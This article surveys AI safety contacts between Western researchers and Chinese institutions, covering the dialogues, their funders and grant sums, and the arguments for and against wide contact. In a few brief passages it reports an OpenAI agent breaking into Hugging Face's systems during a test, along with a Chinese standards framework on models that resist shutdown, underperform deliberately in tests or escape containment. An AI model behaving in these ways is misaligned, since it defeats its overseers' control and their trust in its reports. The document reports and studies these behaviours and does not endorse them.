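# Collaboration between AI safety researchers and Chinese institutions: funders, forms, effects and limits

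## What the links are and how they began

Since the late 2010s, scientists and policy researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have built contacts between China and the West. They meet privately and at public conferences, write reports together, and take posts at one another's institutions. The contacts are contentious because the United States and China lead the world in building AI and their governments treat it as a competition. Supporters see the contacts as a way to reduce a danger that both countries share, using few resources. Critics say the contacts help a rival state catch up, or change nothing in Chinese laboratories and ministries.

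### Terms

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems. The harm may come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, or from people losing control of the system. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

The usual Chinese phrase for "AI safety", 人工智能安全, also covers AI security, which is the protection of models and data from attack. According to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, several influential Chinese industry associations had set up projects under this heading, but worked mainly on data security and on controlling what models output. Chinese work announced as "AI safety" may therefore have little to do with preventing catastrophes.

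Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials. In Track 1.5 talks, officials speak unofficially with private experts. In Track II talks, all the participants are private individuals. The US and Chinese governments' talks on AI, which began in Geneva in May 2024, are Track I. As an example of Track 1.5, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) cites a China–US dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran until 2019 and included serving officials and military officers. Track II talks sometimes become official negotiations, as did those that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

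Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says unofficial dialogue is appealing because private experts usually know their government's position but need not defend it. They can explore ideas that officials cannot, and the same people can build trust over years. She adds that both unofficial tracks work best when they have some connection to the formal policy process. That connection matters because nobody in a Track II meeting can commit a government to anything. Many Chinese participants are only loosely "private", since they work for state universities or state-backed laboratories, or have retired from government.

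*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) uses "safety dialogue" to mean an event where people from a range of countries talk about AI safety. These events are usually closed.

### Four kinds of link

The contacts take four main forms:

- Closed dialogues. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing hold long-running Track II talks on AI and national security, which rest on "mutual interest, not mutual trust", in the words of Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).
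- Open conferences. More than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities, companies and civil society came to a Tsinghua forum in Shanghai in July 2026, as the Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) records.
- Joint research and reports. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known Western AI scientists, share the steering committee of Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) with the heads of leading Chinese institutes.
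- Exchanges of people. Kwan Yee Ng, a programme manager at Concordia AI, is also a research affiliate at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

Closed dialogues attract the most attention, but few of them are about frontier AI. Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024, and only two concentrated on frontier AI safety. The US and China alone had more than 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. Most participants were foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, people from industry or specialists in fields such as biosecurity. So a "US–China dialogue on AI" may well be about weapons and escalation in a crisis rather than whether anyone can control the next generation of models.

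### The institutions

Three of the main Chinese partners are state research bodies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the country's national research organisation, and its Institute of Automation has a centre on AI ethics under Zeng Yi, who recurs in the early history. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) builds advanced models and holds a large annual conference. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, or Shanghai AI Lab, exists mainly to support Chinese industry and to produce technical breakthroughs. It has also published safety tests, including one that checks whether a model will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. (It is not the same body as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute.)

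*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identified BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab as promising partners for Western governments' AI safety institutes. It rated BAAI's work on international cooperation above its technical safety work. Both organizations are primarily AI developers, so foreign researchers who work with them on safety have collaborators whose colleagues are trying to make models more powerful. Much of the argument about the links concerns this overlap.

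Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) studies foreign and security policy and is the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue. In 2026, after the American and Chinese leaders agreed to resume official talks on AI, CISS brought together veterans of Track II meetings to discuss what such exchanges could still add. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) does policy research and has run an annual international forum since 2020. Tsinghua, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab all belong to CnAISDA, the network that China presents abroad as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

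Unlike the other Chinese partners, Concordia AI is neither a university nor a state body. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, its founder, Brian Tse, says it helps write Chinese safety standards and policy, advises AI companies on safety practice, and convenes international discussions. Concordia says that no government funds it. It also publishes much of what English-speaking readers know about AI safety in China, and this calls for some care because it has an interest in showing that Chinese institutions take the subject seriously. Tse sits on a safety committee of China's AI industry alliance and advises the World AI Conference, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. He is also an affiliate of GovAI, a research centre that began at Oxford.

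On the Western side, the nonprofit Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it inside FAR.AI, a nonprofit for technical AI safety research, and it became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to build AI systems that reliably serve human purposes. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) lists the center's director, Stuart Russell, among its own chief scientists on its page *Stuart Russell*. Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are Washington think tanks whose researchers study Chinese AI policy. Brookings is the more important of the two as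 a host of closed talks. Its *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says that both sides deliberately kept their dialogue discreet, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly.

The same small group of people, Russell, Bengio, Tse, Zeng and perhaps a few dozen others, appears repeatedly, sometimes as speakers and sometimes as organisers or co-authors.

### From 2019 to mid-2023

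On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the Beijing AI Principles together with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng Yi led the drafting. The group called for international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Most of the text covers familiar topics such as privacy and fairness, but one clause of BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and of superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Foreign researchers who worried about those risks could now cite a Chinese document, although it was a non-binding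 statement of intent.

Tse worked on one of these early sets of Chinese principles with BAAI. He had studied AI governance at Oxford and, around 2019, advised OpenAI on how to release its early language models. He says he founded Concordia AI around the time he worked with BAAI, to connect the Chinese and Western discussions.

In July 2019, scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions held a closed workshop on trust between cultures in AI. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) drew on that meeting to describe the barriers to cooperation between East Asia, Europe and North America. Its five authors, including Zeng, came from Cambridge and from Chinese institutions.

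They considered mistrust one of the largest barriers and traced it to two sources. Political tension between the US and China had led people to describe AI as a race, and many people believed that Eastern and Western philosophical traditions produce irreconcilable values, particularly on privacy. Other things deepened the mistrust, including the use of AI to track Uighur Muslims in China, Western alarm at China's social credit system, and hostile remarks by American officials. Workshop participants knew of meetings about Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants.

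The authors were also unsure how much any agreement among researchers could influence the US, China or the largest companies. Someone would also have to decide which matters need common rules and which each culture should settle for itself. Distance, immigration restrictions and language were further barriers. Few English speakers can follow Chinese work, though Chinese researchers usually read English.

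ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues were nevertheless optimistic. They argued that people tend to underestimate how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. Their main example was social credit, which Western commentators often took to be a single score covering every citizen. Scholars who had looked closely found separate schemes, with financial institutions giving most of the scores. Where values do differ, they thought people could still accept the same rule for different reasons, as Buddhists and Western liberals do with human rights. To the objection that such rules may be too minimal to mean much, they replied that a rule is more robust when several traditions support it. As an example of experts influencing governments, they cited the arms control specialists who gave Washington and Moscow a shared understanding of the nuclear problem during the Cold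 War.

The paper gives examples of misunderstanding but doesn't measure how much of the mistrust comes from it. Some of its evidence is the overlap in wording between Western documents and the Beijing AI Principles, whose drafting Zeng had led, and the paper acknowledges that countries may interpret the same principle differently in practice. It covers AI ethics as a whole, with catastrophic risk only a part, though it suggests that agreements to avoid threats to safety might be an easier place to start. Its practical proposals (translating key documents, exchanging researchers, planning research jointly) are fairly close to what people later tried. Zeng and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh themselves later chaired the workshop described in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023).

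Translation also caused a small controversy. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* argues that AI which pursues a fixed objective is dangerous, and that designers should instead make machines uncertain about what people want. In October 2020 a user of the internet forum LessWrong asked why Chinese readers did not have the book, in a post titled *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible*. Someone replied by passing on a warning that ideas spread in China face censorship, and that a clumsy first translation can fix the terms permanently. One candidate for "existential risk" was very close to the Chinese name of a computer game. Participants also discussed the worry that an AI built in China would carry Chinese values. One answered that "a bridge that might fall down is not a useful bridge", so nobody gains from a system that escapes its makers' control.

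The Chinese edition did appear, and Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, who led BAAI, endorsed it. Zhang also discussed the book and the safety of AGI with Russell at a leading Chinese AI conference. In 2021 Huang and Gao Wen, both members of a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, wrote an article with colleagues on the risks of AGI. They summarised ways of controlling AGI from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, acknowledged that the subject had received little attention in China, and recommended studying the foreign debate. Less senior researchers showed less interest, and in early 2022 many Chinese safety researchers still worked on making models robust or understandable rather than on how to give an AI the right goals.

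Concordia AI tried to fill that gap. It organised what it called China's first lecture series on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The series had Western speakers such as Paul Christiano and Max Tegmark, and Concordia AI translated technical writing to go with it. It also set up a fellowship for newcomers, and in June 2023 it co-hosted a full day on safety and alignment at BAAI's annual conference. IDAIS first met that October.

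### Three views of the links

People who favour wide contact want scientists from both sides to meet often and discuss most topics related to AI risk. Guest and colleagues called safety dialogues a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. One of those colleagues, Heide, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum.

A more cautious camp would cooperate only on selected subjects. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends official talks on subjects including how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep them from non-state groups. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* looks for safety topics that the two sides can discuss without spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or revealing what their own systems can already do.

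Others want no cooperation at all. In their view Chinese institutions answer to the Chinese state, and whatever those institutions learn can serve it.

Part of the disagreement is about values and how far to trust the Chinese government, but much of it is about facts. People disagree about whether anything said at these meetings reaches those who decide what to build and changes their decisions, and whether researchers can share what makes a model safer without sharing what makes it more capable. They also disagree about how freely Chinese professors can speak, who in Beijing listens to them, and how much contact American and Chinese laws still allow.

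## Who pays for the links

A few private donors pay for much of the Western side of these contacts. The published grants to the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, come mainly from three sources. Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gave the most. Its money comes largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, whose foundation Good Ventures pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The second source is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype and gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The third is the Packard Foundation, a Californian family foundation. Its page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists its two grants under the Forum's legal name.

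### The grants on record

The last row of the table is an earlier grant for work on biosecurity, which also involved a centre in Beijing.

| Funder | Recipient | Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Safe AI Forum | No date given | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Work on AI policy |
| Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safe AI Forum | 2024 | $580,000 | General support |
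| Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | IDAIS | 2024 | $500,000 | General support of the dialogues |
| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | 2025 | $300,000 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | 2026 | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS |
| Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | Carnegie Endowment | No date given; three years | $613,380 | Chinese and Indian views of biosecurity risks |

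Tallinn made two separate grants in the same year to nearly the same cause. The $580,000 grant came from the main process of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), in which organisations apply for money. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes the process as it ran a year later: twelve recommenders each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each recommender. FAR.AI received this grant because, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) records, it had been the Forum's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without its own charitable status.

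The $500,000 came from a smaller group and went to the Forum's own legal entity. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, Tallinn and two advisers discuss possible grants with two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each one. The committee looks for projects itself and does not take applications. So the donor's side approached the dialogue's organisers, or at least chose them without a competition.

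Only $950,000 of the money was designated for IDAIS. The Forum can spend the rest on its broader work on international cooperation against extreme AI risks. It is not known how much of Open Philanthropy's $1.17 million paid for meetings with Chinese scientists.

The Carnegie grant is even further from AI. Carnegie planned to work with its centres at Tsinghua University and in Delhi to learn how people in China and India saw the dangers of new biotechnology, and how engaged policymakers there were with them. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as pandemic preparedness. The table includes it because it shows that Open Philanthropy was already paying an American institution to study catastrophic risks with help from a base in Beijing.

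### How large the sums are

The grants to the Forum, including those for IDAIS, total $2,697,513. Open Philanthropy gave 43 per cent of this, Tallinn 40 per cent and the Packard Foundation 17 per cent. The Carnegie grant brings the total to $3,310,893.

The funding in the table is fairly small by the standards of AI safety philanthropy. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI* (2025) grant provides $6.65 million over two years for a single programme of events and outreach to build the field of AI safety. One year of that grant roughly equals the table's total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected Tallinn's 2025 round to distribute $34.92 million, and it lists nothing for the Forum or IDAIS in that round or the 2026 round.

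Supporters of the contacts therefore seem to be right that they cost little money, though they may take a lot of time from a few senior scientists, and nobody has estimated what that time is worth. The small number of donors makes the dialogues fragile. The Packard Foundation's grants each run for twelve months, and the second was half the size of the first. If either of the two largest donors stopped giving, the Forum would have to replace about two-fifths of its known income.

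The total is a minimum because some funding cannot be traced to specific activities. FAR.AI organised the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 with the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts conferences, according to FAR.AI's announcement *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). That year Tallinn gave FAR.AI about $3.6 million in general support. Some of that money may have paid for the meeting, but general support is not earmarked, and the partners published no budget.

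### Hosts, think tanks and students

Some funders have published no amounts. Brookings credits the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation with funding its dialogue with Tsinghua on AI and national security. The first is a Los Angeles think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, and the second is the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met regularly in neutral countries and had held nine meetings by February 2024. Brookings names no funder in its 2026 podcast about the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the two still pay for it.

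The Berggruen Institute also supported IDAIS. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) states that the Forum held the third meeting, in September 2024, "in collaboration with the Berggruen Institute". The journalist Meaghan Tobin reported that the participants met for three days in Venice at the Casa dei Tre Oci, a building that belongs to Nicolas Berggruen. The use of such a venue is worth a good deal of money, but no list of grants includes it.

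Other donors pay Western researchers to study China or its relations with the United States, which involves less contact with Chinese institutions. The clearest case is the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose researchers work on China, technology and US–China relations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants to the Lab every year from 2022 to 2026. They started at $10,000 and reached $1,395,000 in 2026, of which Moskovitz gave $1,246,000. Altogether the Lab received $2,357,000, plus up to $445,000 more if it raised money elsewhere. That is not far below the known total for the Forum, and the 2026 sum alone exceeds both of Tallinn's grants for the dialogues.

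The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, funds doctoral students through its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*. Each fellow gets five years of tuition and fees, $40,000 a year to live on at universities in the US, Britain or Canada, and $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. That comes to $210,000 per student before tuition. The Institute names five fellows in the classes of 2025 and 2026, at King's College London, Johns Hopkins, Southern Denmark, Cambridge and Oxford. None is at a Chinese university. The Oxford Internet Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* describes one project, which compares how the United States, China and other states seek status and legitimacy through AI. This is ordinary academic work in international relations. The fellowships might produce people who can run a dialogue well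 in ten years' time, but they don't by themselves bring anyone into contact with Chinese scientists.

The Institute took no applications in autumn 2026. It said it was pausing all its fellowships to reconsider their direction and had no date for resuming them.

### How money reaches Chinese institutions, or fails to

Every recipient in the table is American. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants, which goes back to 2019, includes organizations in Britain, the Czech Republic, Israel, Australia and Singapore, but no Chinese university, laboratory or company.

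Chinese law is probably one reason. China's law on overseas nonprofits, in force since January 2017, applies to foundations, think tanks and similar bodies from outside the mainland. An organisation that wants a permanent presence must register an office with the police and have an approved Chinese government body as its sponsor. For a temporary activity, it needs a Chinese partner, such as a public institution, to file the plan with the police. An organisation that has done neither may not operate on the mainland or pay people there to act on its behalf. The law also bars overseas nonprofits from funding political activities but leaves that term vague, which is a problem for a foundation whose stated purpose is "AI policy".

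Separate rules govern scientific exchange between foreign and Chinese universities or research institutes, so two laboratories can probably arrange a joint project more easily than a foundation can make a grant to a Chinese policy group. American tax law also requires a private US foundation that supports a foreign body either to establish that the body is equivalent to an American charity or to supervise how it spends the money.

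Funders can avoid most of these difficulties by spending the money outside China. A Western nonprofit can hire the staff, book the venue and invite Chinese scientists to Venice or Oxfordshire without making a grant to any Chinese institution. The published grant descriptions do not show whether the organisers pay their Chinese guests' fares or whether anyone receives a fee. The records contain no example of Western charity money building up Chinese laboratories, which worries some critics. Their stronger concern is that knowledge can pass to Chinese guests as easily at a meeting in Venice as at one in Beijing.

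Outsiders rely so heavily on Concordia AI's reports that its finances matter more to them than those of any other Chinese partner. Concordia says no government funds it, which would leave private donors, foundations and paying clients. It does not appear among the grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Concordia advises AI companies and also runs a platform that, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, independently evaluates the safety of frontier models. If companies pay for the advice, some of them may be paying the organisation that grades them. That would be a conflict of interest, as it is for auditors, and a published breakdown of Concordia's income would show whether it exists.

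The other main Chinese partners are state bodies, funded largely with public money. Tobin noted that some of the institutions whose scientists came to Venice are state-funded and advise the government. So when a Tsinghua professor spends three days at a dialogue, the Chinese state pays the professor's salary, though a Western donor may pay for the hotel. If staff time and buildings are counted, China's public contribution to the links could well be larger than all the grants in the table. Nobody can check this, because nobody separates the cost of foreign dialogue from the rest of a university's budget.

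By spring 2024, Chinese experts were discussing minimum levels of funding for safety research inside China. In October 2026, Concordia AI listed "AI safety funding" among the topics of its regular briefing, alongside a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. More domestic money would make Chinese safety researchers less dependent on foreign interest, but it would also give the state more say over which risks they study.

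### Whether the funders bias the work

There are ordinary reasons to ask what the donors want, apart from the accusations some American politicians have made about foreign money in this field. The main Western funders of IDAIS already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A sceptic could reasonably call it circular that they fund meetings about that danger, which then produce statements that it is serious.

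A dialogue's subject seems to be related to who funds it. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who worry about losing control of AI, support a dialogue about that risk. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the Brookings talks, which deal with weapons and military escalation. But this is weak evidence that funders influence the subject, since organisers who already have a subject in mind also seek donors who care about it.

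The Future of Life Institute is more explicit about what it wants. Its call for applicants defines the field as research that "explores risk reduction in US-China relations in AI". Someone who thinks the United States should just win the race would struggle to write a proposal that fits. But the institute also asks what makes AI "more or less amenable" to engagement, and it cites work arguing that arms control for military AI is unlikely because military systems will look the same as civilian ones. A funded student could therefore conclude that cooperation won't work.

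The Berggruen Institute hosted the Venice meeting, and its president, Dawn Nakagawa, attended and signed the statement. The Institute's magazine, *Noema*, then published *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article by its editor-in-chief, Nathan Gardels. He reprinted the recommendations in full, wrote of their "historic significance" and called their authors "disinterested scientists". One recommendation was that governments, philanthropists and companies pay for global funds for research on AI safety and verification, with a target equal to a third of all spending on AI research and development. Several of the signatories work in that field, so they were not entirely disinterested. They may still be right about the target, but *Noema* is not the best place to look for an assessment of the recommendations, because its publisher hosted the meeting.

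Some of the funders also have less obvious ties to AI companies. Anthropic, a leading American developer, announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large investment round and that Moskovitz had taken part. Tallinn and the Packard Foundation also contribute to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a research programme of more than $10 million, together with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. There is no sign that any of the companies' contributions to this separate fund reach IDAIS. It is hard to say which way the funders' ties would bias a dialogue with China, because an investor in an American company might want Chinese rivals to accept strict safety limits or might prefer no contact with them at all.

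Grantees and funders mostly address concerns about industry money rather than dependence on a few philanthropists. FAR.AI, on its page *We are committed to transparency*, says that it relies on philanthropy to stay independent and to work on areas that profit-making AI developers neglect. The Future of Life Institute presents its technical fellowships as a way to build a research community without financial conflicts of interest. Both are reasonable answers to concerns about industry influence, but they leave the dependence on philanthropists unaddressed. Brookings comes closer by pointing to the variety of its funders and saying that each publication represents only its authors' views. But that disclaimer covers only publications, and most of what happens in a closed dialogue is never published.

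The donors' other grants are better evidence. In 2024 the committee that gave $500,000 to IDAIS also gave $300,000 to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Tallinn has also funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, both of which recommend limiting talks to selected subjects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund appears to fund people across most of the debate about China rather than to support a single conclusion. Because the organisers of dialogues and the researchers who advise on what those dialogues should cover get money from the same person, they may hesitate to call each other's work useless.

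The senior scientists are harder to suspect of serving the donors' interests. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and do not need the Forum's money to have a career. There is no public case of a funder changing the text of an IDAIS statement. Donors probably exert influence mostly by deciding which meetings take place and who organises them. The organisers depend more on donors than the scientists do, because they must ask for new grants every year or two, so their reports of success deserve more caution than the views of the people they invite.

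## The case for wide contact between scientists

Supporters of wide contact argue that an AI system that escapes its developers' control, or helps someone make a biological weapon, could do harm far from the country that built it. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, describes a recent example in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). During a test, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open Chinese model from the company Z.ai then helped to contain it. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can get outside the company that runs them, but weaker evidence for contact between scientists, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States and anyone can download an open model without meeting its makers.

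Xiao also worries that a malfunctioning system might do something that looks like a deliberate cyberattack, which is a better argument for wide contact. A government that distrusts its rival may have little time to work out what happened. Experts who already know their counterparts in the other country could help, if officials ask them.

The United States and China build most of the leading models, so a safety practice that only American companies follow would leave much of the danger in place. Guest and colleagues add that the two countries are unlikely to share safety information unless somebody arranges it, because relations between them are so poor.

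Rivalry also discourages caution. A developer that delays a model for extra testing loses ground if its competitors don't, and the same is true of governments. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. One of them, a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, suggests that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. It also suggests that better safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. This second result weakens the case for sharing safety techniques more than the case for the two sides agreeing on limits.

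Supporters think scientists can start cooperating on AI safety before governments are ready. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier AI while governments have the power to act on it. After the Geneva talks of May 2024, the US and Chinese governments went more than two years without another round, but scientists kept meeting. After the second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio said that the leading countries "need to collaborate to better understand and mitigate those risks" (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024).

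The case for wide contact also depends on the view that trust grows out of repeated and fairly open conversation, and that nobody knows in advance which conversations will matter. Without that view, someone could accept all of the arguments above and still want scientists to discuss only a few safe subjects.

### How organisers expect a dialogue to work

Guest and colleagues envision meetings about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Most participants would be technical AI researchers, and none would represent a government. The hope is that influential people around the world would come to understand the risks better and worry about them more, which should improve their decisions. The meetings might also lead to deeper cooperation, such as a treaty or an international regulator. Guest and colleagues expect most of the influence to come afterwards, when participants talk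 privately with people at their own institutions.

Much of their advice follows from that expectation. Organisers should invite people with good connections at home, because a scientist nobody listens to can change little. Participants should be free to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. The venue should be in a country on fairly good terms with both sides, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and the programme should leave time for meals and excursions. If the whole group gets stuck, a smaller group from one profession may do better. The authors take an example from a handbook on unofficial diplomacy, in which Indian and Pakistani submariners might get further than their full delegations.

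They also favour inviting people from other countries, so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers. This is difficult because, of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, India is the only one besides the United States and China that is not a clear American ally. A "global" meeting could easily seat a few Chinese scientists opposite a large group from countries allied with the United States.

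The advice comes from three past examples, from handbooks written mainly for people who mediate violent conflicts, and from the authors' own experience, which they say included little work on safety dialogues. The advice is sensible, but nobody had tested it on AI.

Guest and colleagues warn that a dialogue could do harm in three ways. First, talk of catastrophe implies that AI will be extremely powerful, and some listeners may conclude that their own side should get it first. Guest and colleagues had repeatedly seen people react this way, at least for a while. Second, a dialogue can discredit the people who attend, if others at home think they are helping an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. Third, participants may reveal how to make AI more capable, because safety and capability are hard to separate in a technical conversation.

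They consider the last risk small because a researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it, and one who wants to keep it secret will probably do so at a dialogue too. As a precaution, organisers can rule out discussion of technical specifics and, where possible, not invite people who build the most advanced systems. This reasoning works for findings that fit in a paper but is less convincing for practical know-how, which people mostly pick up by working together.

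### Why publish a statement that binds nobody

Critics object that joint statements require nothing of their signatories, who can call for restraint while their employers carry on as before. Supporters reply that a public statement creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Guest and colleagues worry that American and Chinese developers might both skip safety measures because each expects the other to do so. If leading experts from both countries publicly say they are worried, it is harder for either side to assume that the other doesn't take the danger seriously.

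A simple game shows when this could matter. Suppose each government can either restrain its AI developers or race. Joint restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing while the other side holds back is worth 3, a race by both is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. These numbers are invented, but they describe two governments that prefer joint restraint and fear holding back alone. Let *p* be the probability that one government assigns to its rival holding back. For that government, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If each government thinks the other has only a one-half chance of holding back, both will race, even though both prefer joint restraint. Anything that raises both estimates above two-thirds will lead both to hold back.

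If a government thinks that racing alone is worth 5, because it expects the winner to dominate the world, then racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. Reassurance cannot help in that case. Only inspections, penalties or a change of mind about what winning is worth could make restraint attractive.

The objection that signatories risk little has some force even in the first version of the game. A government that intends to race still gains if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to encourage friendly statements. A statement by scientists is therefore poor evidence of what their government intends, though it is better evidence about the danger. If leaders come to believe that the winner of a race may lose control of its own system, they may value winning at less than 5. Persuading them of this seems to be the most useful thing a statement could do. Some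 signatories also risk more than critics allow, because signing can damage their reputations at home. Guest and colleagues suggest keeping some participants' names private to protect them, although a statement with fewer well-known names attracts less attention.

Some supporters think the Chinese government has already signalled that it wants to cooperate. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that China has consistently shown willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo quotes Xi Jinping, who told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". It also quotes scientists, including Andrew Yao, one of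 the leaders of CnAISDA, who warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks.

The memo's best evidence is a framework that China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI published in September 2026. It covers reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly in tests and breaking out of containment. A technical document is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech to foreign guests. But MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements, and many of them call for "global governance" without accepting any particular limit or inspection. Xiao, who wants the official talks to succeed, writes that Beijing has not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for them.

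### Pugwash

The favourite precedent for such contact is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. About thirty met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The conferences and one of their founders, Joseph Rotblat, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels compares IDAIS to Pugwash and credits Pugwash with influencing several treaties, including those on nuclear testing, proliferation and missile defence.

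Soviet participants made similar claims. In a 1972 report, Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, listed six agreements as results of Pugwash proposals, according to extracts in a presentation hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) write in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that he was trying to justify continued government support.

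The best-studied case is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles. The reasons for limiting defences are counterintuitive, and American scientists had to explain them. If one country can shoot down incoming missiles, its rival's cheapest response is to build more missiles. Defences also encourage a first strike in a crisis, because the side that strikes first then needs to stop only a weakened retaliation. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) reports that American scientists put the case against missile defence to senior Soviet scientists in 1964 and proposed a treaty.

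Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* examines each step from those conversations to the treaty, relying heavily on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. There is strong evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of their delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who met him before and after those meetings credited them with the change. Much of the persuading happened in smaller talks outside the main conferences, but these depended on relationships that Pugwash had created.

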